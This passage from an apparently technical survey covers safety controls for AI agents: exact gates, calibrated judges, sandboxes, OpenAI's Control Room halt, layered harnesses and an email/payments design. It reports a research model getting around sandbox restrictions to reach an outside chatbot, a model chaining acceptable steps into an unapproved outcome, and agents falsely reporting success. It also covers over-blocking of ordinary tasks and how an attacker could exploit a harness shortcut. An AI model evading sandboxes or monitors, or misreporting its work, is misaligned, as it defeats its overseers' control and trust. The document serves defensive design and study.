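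Strict rules can still keep an agent from completing ordinary tasks. In the EvoSafeHarness tests, Progent reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 14.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.1% to 56.4%. Ray's closed-loop test showed a similar loss when a weak judge blocked most calls.

What an agent does after a check refuses an action depends largely on whether it has a permitted alternative and knows about it. Santos-Grueiro asked agents to fix software bugs and publish the result, then withdrew their permission to publish to the live system without telling them. The gate refused every attempt to publish to that system. The instructions named a test system where the agents could still publish, and in 11 of 12 cases agents running on GPT, Fable and Sonnet models published there instead.

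## Which mechanisms suit which deployments, and how should they be combined?

Seven questions settle most of the choice between mechanisms:

- Can anyone write the rule exactly? If so, software can enforce it before the action and give a deterministic guarantee. A rule about meaning needs a judge, or a stricter rule that software can check.
- Can the operator undo the action? If so, a late check can restore a snapshot. If not, the check has to run before the effect commits.
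- Does the operator have the model's token scores? With them, a mask can steer the model towards a permitted call, which tends to raise task success. Without them, a gate can still block forbidden calls.
- Is the workflow fixed? If so, software can search every path through it before release.
- Will the inputs be hostile? Attackers who write text that a judge reads can raise its miss rate far above the calibrated level, so permissions, source labels and sandboxes become more important.
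- How much delay is acceptable? An exact gate usually takes milliseconds, a model judge needs another model call, and a person may take minutes or hours.
- Is a person available, and how often would the agent interrupt them? Approvals work best when they are rare, because attention drops as prompts accumulate.

Exactness and reversibility matter most when choosing mechanisms for a deployment. Exactness limits how strong the guarantee can be, and reversibility determines how late a check can run and still prevent harm.

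| Mechanism | Intervention point | Guarantee | Main assumption | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask or grammar | Decoding | Deterministic for the form and permitted values of a call | The mask encodes the rule correctly | Robots; services that run their own model |
| Soft change to token scores | Decoding | None | The predicted risks are roughly right | Robots, for preferences |
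| Gate with an exact rule | Before an action | Deterministic | Every route passes through the gate, and its records are correct | Customer service and payments |
| Tracking of information sources | Before an action | Deterministic | The source labels are complete | Agents that read hostile text |
| Sandbox | Before an action (each file access or connection) | Deterministic for access | The configuration is right and has no exploitable flaw | Coding and research agents |
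| Calibrated judge | Before an action | Statistical | New violations resemble the calibration sample | Stable services with rules about meaning |
| Uncalibrated judge or person | Before an action | None | The reviewer notices the problem | Rare or unusual requests |
| Snapshot and rollback | After an action | Deterministic for the saved state | The snapshot is complete and nothing has left it | Coding agents |
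| Monitor with a central halt | After an action | Deterministic for the halt, none for detection | All model output passes through the halt system | Research agents |
| Search of a workflow graph | Before deployment | Deterministic | The running workflow matches the graph | Customer service with fixed steps |
| Declared test suite | Before deployment | Coverage-based | The list includes the situations that matter | All five settings below |
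| Alignment training | Before deployment | None | Behaviour in training carries over to deployment | All five settings below |

### Customer service and payments

Most rules for a customer-service agent concern identities, amounts and permissions, so software can check them exactly. Refunds and payments are hard to reverse, and some customers lie to get them. The main mechanism is therefore an exact gate that allows only listed tools and keeps running totals, and a person confirms unusual requests. If the company fixes the workflow in advance, it can also search that workflow for paths that skip a check.

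Sohail and Haider built a design of this kind into a business application that is already in use. The application publishes a list of actions, each with its inputs, permissions and validation code. The model receives only the actions the current user may take. It proposes one, and the application carries it out through its own code, so the model never gets direct access to the database.

The permission filter and the separation between customers' workspaces give deterministic guarantees, because code enforces them whatever the model writes. The design was also 13 to 18 times faster than doing the same tasks by hand. However, a user can still confirm the wrong record. Checks on actions also don't cover what the agent tells a customer, such as a promise of a refund it cannot issue.

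A company that runs an open model on its own servers can also add Agent-C's backtracking, which saves tokens and raises task success somewhat.

### Coding agents

A coding agent mostly changes files that its operator can restore, but it may also install packages, read web pages and run unattended for hours. These conditions favour a sandbox with snapshots, plus a judge for the few actions that need to leave the sandbox.

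OpenAI's Codex works this way, apart from the snapshots, which the developer has to arrange. Its users once had to choose between frequent approval prompts and a "Full Access" mode that enforced no limits. In April 2026 OpenAI added a third option, in which a second agent reviews actions at the edge of the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

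- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3. These numbers depend on the sandbox's settings and the type of work. They also can't be used to calculate the miss rate, because they don't include how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

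According to its documentation, OpenAI designed the reviewer to stop agents from sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for login credentials, broadly weakening security settings or causing serious irreversible damage. Only the sandbox gives a deterministic guarantee, which covers files and connections. Neither prevents an agent from ruining the project folder it has permission to edit, so the developer still needs a backup.

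Anthropic describes the same trade-off for Claude Code. A sandbox is safe but takes work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a refusal by auto mode's classifier in about 10% of its session transcripts. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure alone cannot establish either point because it counts correct refusals and false blocks together.

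Agents that keep running between tasks need further controls. For agents like OpenClaw, OpenAI combines Codex's sandbox and reviewer with trusted services outside the agent, a separate identity for each agent, and records of what it does. A separate identity lets an administrator withdraw one agent's access without locking out its owner.

### Browser agents

A browser agent reads pages that anyone may have written, so its designer should expect planted instructions. The agent's actions are also harder to check than tool calls. A gate can compare the amount in `transfer(to: "Dana", amount: 200)` with a cap, but to check a click it has to determine from the page what the button does, and the page may change between the check and the click.

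Designers can regain some certainty by limiting where the agent can go, for example with a filter on web requests that runs outside the model, such as ceLLMate's. Designers can also take purchases out of the browser and give the agent a payment tool with named arguments, so that an exact gate applies again. If neither is practical, the user should confirm the seller and the final price just before the purchase. Separating the plan from the data, as CaMeL does, is harder in a browser because the agent often has to read a page before deciding on its next step.

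Codex can also operate other programs on the user's computer through a feature called Computer Use. OpenAI does not let the automatic reviewer approve access to an app, so the request still goes to the user. The user's approval controls which apps the agent can operate, but it guarantees nothing about what the agent does within them. Text planted in an approved app could still cause the agent to buy an attacker's product.

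### Robots

A robot's operator often runs the model directly and has access to its token scores, so hard masks can be used. Physical harm may be impossible to undo, and a person or a large model would be too slow to approve each movement of an arm. Hard masks suit rules about position, such as staying out of a forbidden zone, and a separate controller can limit speed and force. Rules with deadlines need a mask that looks ahead.

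A wet floor or a faulty sensor can invalidate the predictions these guarantees depend on. Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from simulated homes and driving simulators, so it is weaker than the evidence for coding agents in daily use.

Stopping is not always safe for a robot either. If a household robot halts outside the kitchen with the stove on, the danger continues. The designer has to choose a safe fallback for each situation, such as returning to turn off the stove. The mask does not guarantee that the robot will follow instructions like "don't disturb the residents", which still need a judge.

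### Research agents inside AI companies

AI companies run agents on models they have not finished training or testing, so past behaviour is a poor guide to future behaviour. Some of these models can also find flaws in the software that contains them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different protections for different stages. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and its frontier models have no live internet access. It reviews safety before employees may use a model for practical work, and again before outside release. As access widens, the model's own alignment and the controls around it become more important.

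OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment. It stopped relying on sandboxing alone after a July incident involving the company Hugging Face.

Checks on single actions proved too narrow for long-running agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose steps could each look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use and added a monitor that reads the whole trace and can pause a session until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier problems, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

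A monitor is useful only if someone can stop the run it flags. In September 2026 a research model got around its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

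In November the company introduced a central halt system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A research job requests an identification number from Control Room when it starts. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
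3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room marks it as terminated, and the engines refuse all its later requests.

The model can keep producing output for the job for at most 35 seconds after the order. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier answers that lets the system handle a large volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request.

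OpenAI put the halt in the inference engines because researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it often. All research jobs need model output, which comes through a few shared routes, so one check covers every job.

The 35-second limit on the halt is a deterministic guarantee, provided every request passes through the check. It does not cover the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which made up most of the delay in September. Control Room also does not prevent a model from attempting something risky (NDTV, *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*). A program the agent has already started could keep running after the model stops responding.

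Detection itself has several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the findings.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. An approved safety case can therefore justify running a job without guaranteeing how the agent will behave.

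### What a second judge adds

Suppose two judges check every action, each misses 10% of violations, and the gate blocks an action if either judge flags it. A violation gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

If both judges miss exactly the same violations, the joint miss rate is 10% and the second judge adds nothing. In general, for two judges with the same miss rate β and a correlation ρ between their misses,

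joint miss rate = β² + ρβ(1 − β).

With β = 10%, a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, almost four times the figure for independent errors.

Engineers can measure the overlap directly by running both judges on known violations. If each judge misses 100 out of 1,000, and 40 of those are missed by both, the joint miss rate is 4%. Engineers can also treat the pair as a single judge whose score is the higher of the two, and calibrate that score. Nineteen known violations are then still enough for a 5% limit on a single action.

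The second judge also adds false blocks. If each judge wrongly blocks 5% of compliant actions, together they wrongly block between 5% and 10%, or 9.75% if their errors are independent. Requiring both judges to agree before the gate blocks an action would reduce false blocks, but it would raise the miss rate to 19% if their errors are independent.

Two checks that use different prompts to the same model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. A better combination is two checks that use different evidence, such as a model that reads an email's text and software that tracks where the text came from.

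### When one layer can skip the next

Combined layers give less protection if one layer can approve an action without checks by the others. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose four layers filter incoming text, judge proposed calls, limit tool permissions and restore saved states. The permission check runs before the judge, so the judge doesn't have to assess calls that the harness would refuse anyway. This order doesn't reduce safety, because passing the permission check does not exempt a call from the judge.

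The judging layer has a riskier shortcut. Simple rules give each call a risk score from 0 to 1. The harness approves scores below 0.3 at once, blocks scores of 0.7 or more and sends the rest to a model. A violation that the rules score too low never reaches the model. Suppose the rules wrongly clear 8% of violations and pass the others to a judge that misses 10%. The total miss rate is

8% + 92% × 10% = 17.2%,

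which is worse than using the judge alone.

Codex's sandbox also lets most actions skip the reviewer. This is easier to justify than letting actions skip review under a rule that only estimates their risk to be low, because the sandbox limits the damage they can do.

SafeHarness limits its shortcut when there are signs of trouble. If the filter finds a suspected injection, the next call must go to the model judge. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions triggered a violation, all later calls must go to the judge. When the judge confirms an attack, the harness restores the last saved state and withdraws the most dangerous class of tools. It withdraws another class after each further alarm, until the agent can only read, and restores one class after five safe actions in a row. An attacker who knew this could wait for five harmless actions. Lin, Liu and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to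 the defences for future work.

### What happened when researchers removed layers

An *ablation study* removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Published studies of layered agents have mostly compared whole configurations instead, so they provide better evidence that layers help than that any particular layer is necessary.

Sohail and Haider's business assistant completed fewer tasks when they switched off several of its layers at once, contrary to the common assumption that safety checks make an agent less useful. With the layers on, rejected requests returned specific errors, so the model could correct its requests in fewer turns. When they were off, the model retried after vague errors or wrongly reported success. The full system failed to finish two tasks, but neither failure changed anything in the application.

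Sohail and Haider credit two layers with preventing changes to the wrong record, the question about ambiguous names and the request for confirmation. They did not test the layers separately. Even if the 25 trials had been random draws from real use, observing no unsafe actions would only put a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the rate of such actions.

The SafeHarness tests are larger, with 200 tasks that use simulated tools. Each task was run once without an attack and once under each of five attacks. The table gives the results for a simple agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning. The first column leaves out runs in which the agent produced no meaningful response.

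| Protection | Unsafe behaviour | Completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 45.6% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 40.7% | 55.7% |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 47.2% | 49.9% |
| Pattern filter and a model that audits reasoning | 46.8% | 49.5% |
| SafeHarness, all four layers | 28.7% | 67.5% |

The full system reduced unsafe behavior the most, but the agent still behaved unsafely in more than a quarter of runs. Safety rules in the prompt, which guarantee nothing, achieved nearly half of that reduction, more than either filter did.

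No version of the test removed one layer at a time, so the results do not support the claim by Lin, Liu and colleagues that feedback between the layers is especially valuable against combined attacks. Supporting that claim would require a comparison with the same four layers working separately.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model, both judged tool calls during the run and graded the results afterwards. If it missed a violation in both roles, the harness would allow the action and the grader would count the run as safe. Rule-based checks would catch some of these cases, but the true rate of unsafe behaviour may be higher than reported.

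The layers reduced the share of tasks with a meaningful response more when a second agent criticised the first agent's proposals, from 86.5% to 77.9%. Lin, Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to blocked unsafe actions, but the share also fell in runs without an attack, from 81.5% to 69.5%.

When VeriGuard's developers added its components one at a time, attacks stopped before they added the formal proof. A proof can still be worthwhile because it covers cases that no benchmark includes, a benefit that an ablation on a benchmark cannot measure.

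### A full design for the email and payments assistant

The assistant needs two tools, `send_email` and `transfer`. It has no shell or browser, and a sandbox blocks all other connections from its tools. The harness keeps the bank and mail credentials where the model cannot read them. Every email and transfer must then pass through one gate. Before each release, engineers try to reach the bank from inside the sandbox, and they go ahead with the release only if the attempt fails.

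To enforce the payment cap, the gate keeps one daily total per person, so Dana's two accounts share one limit. It checks the total and reserves the new amount in one atomic step before it contacts the bank, so two simultaneous payments cannot together exceed the cap. A payment with an unknown outcome stays in the total. The harness stores the totals outside any snapshot, so a rollback cannot reset them. Under these conditions, the cap holds on every run.

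Other exact rules reduce the risk of paying a swindler or paying twice for the same repair. The gate allows transfers only to registered payees. Each transfer must include an invoice number, which the gate accepts only once. When an amount comes from an email, the user approves the payee, the amount and that version of the invoice together. If Dana changes the invoice, the user must approve it again. A convincing false invoice could still deceive the user.

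The revocation rule depends on current information. If the gate relied on a stored answer for up to 35 seconds, as a cache like Control Room's might, the assistant could keep sending emails for that long after the user revokes access. A personal assistant handles few enough messages for the gate to check every time, and the gate blocks the message if it gets no answer. The user's "revoke" button also cancels the assistant's login at the mail provider and the bank, because access could otherwise change between the gate's check and the sending. Once a provider has recorded the cancellation, it accepts nothing further from the assistant, though it may still deliver an email it accepted just before.

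The personal-data rule is the hardest. To allow email to recipients who are not on the approved list, the designer combines two checks:

- Source tracking flags an email if it may depend on a labelled source, such as a medical letter or the address book.
- A calibrated judge reads the text and flags anything that seems to reveal personal data.

If either check flags an email to an unlisted recipient, the gate holds it until the user decides whether to release it. Source tracking misses facts that the user typed into an unlabelled chat, while the judge misses facts that are worded unusually. Both could miss a neighbour's illness if the user mentioned it obliquely in the chat.

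If an episode includes at most 10 emails to unlisted recipients and the designer accepts a 5% risk of a leak per episode, engineers need at least 199 known violations to calibrate the pair. A single user will not have that many, so the company that sells the assistant has to collect them from realistic use. The bound does not cover leaks that occur when a user wrongly releases a held email, and it no longer holds if attackers or a new model change the kinds of violation that occur.

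With deterministic guarantees for the cap and revocation, the risks of breaking each of the three rules add up to at most

0% + 0% + 5% = 5% per episode,

provided all the assumptions hold. Restricting email to approved recipients would reduce it to zero.

Now suppose the user writes, "Pay Dana's repair bill and tell Luis why the next repair has to wait." Dana has received nothing today, and Luis is not on the approved list.

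1. The assistant finds Dana's invoice for $200 in the inbox. Because the amount comes from an email, the harness shows the user the payee, the amount and the invoice, and the user approves.
2. The gate confirms that the user has not revoked access, reserves $200 of the $500 and sends the payment. The bank's record, not the model's own report, counts as evidence that the payment went through.
3. The assistant reads a tenant's medical letter and drafts an email saying that the tenant upstairs has just come home from surgery. The letter is a labelled source, so the gate holds the draft and returns the reason.
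4. The assistant writes instead that the repair will have to wait until next week. The gate holds this version too, because it cannot tell that the letter no longer affects the text. The user reads it, sees nothing private and releases it.
5. If the user revokes access before releasing the email, the harness deletes it from the queue.
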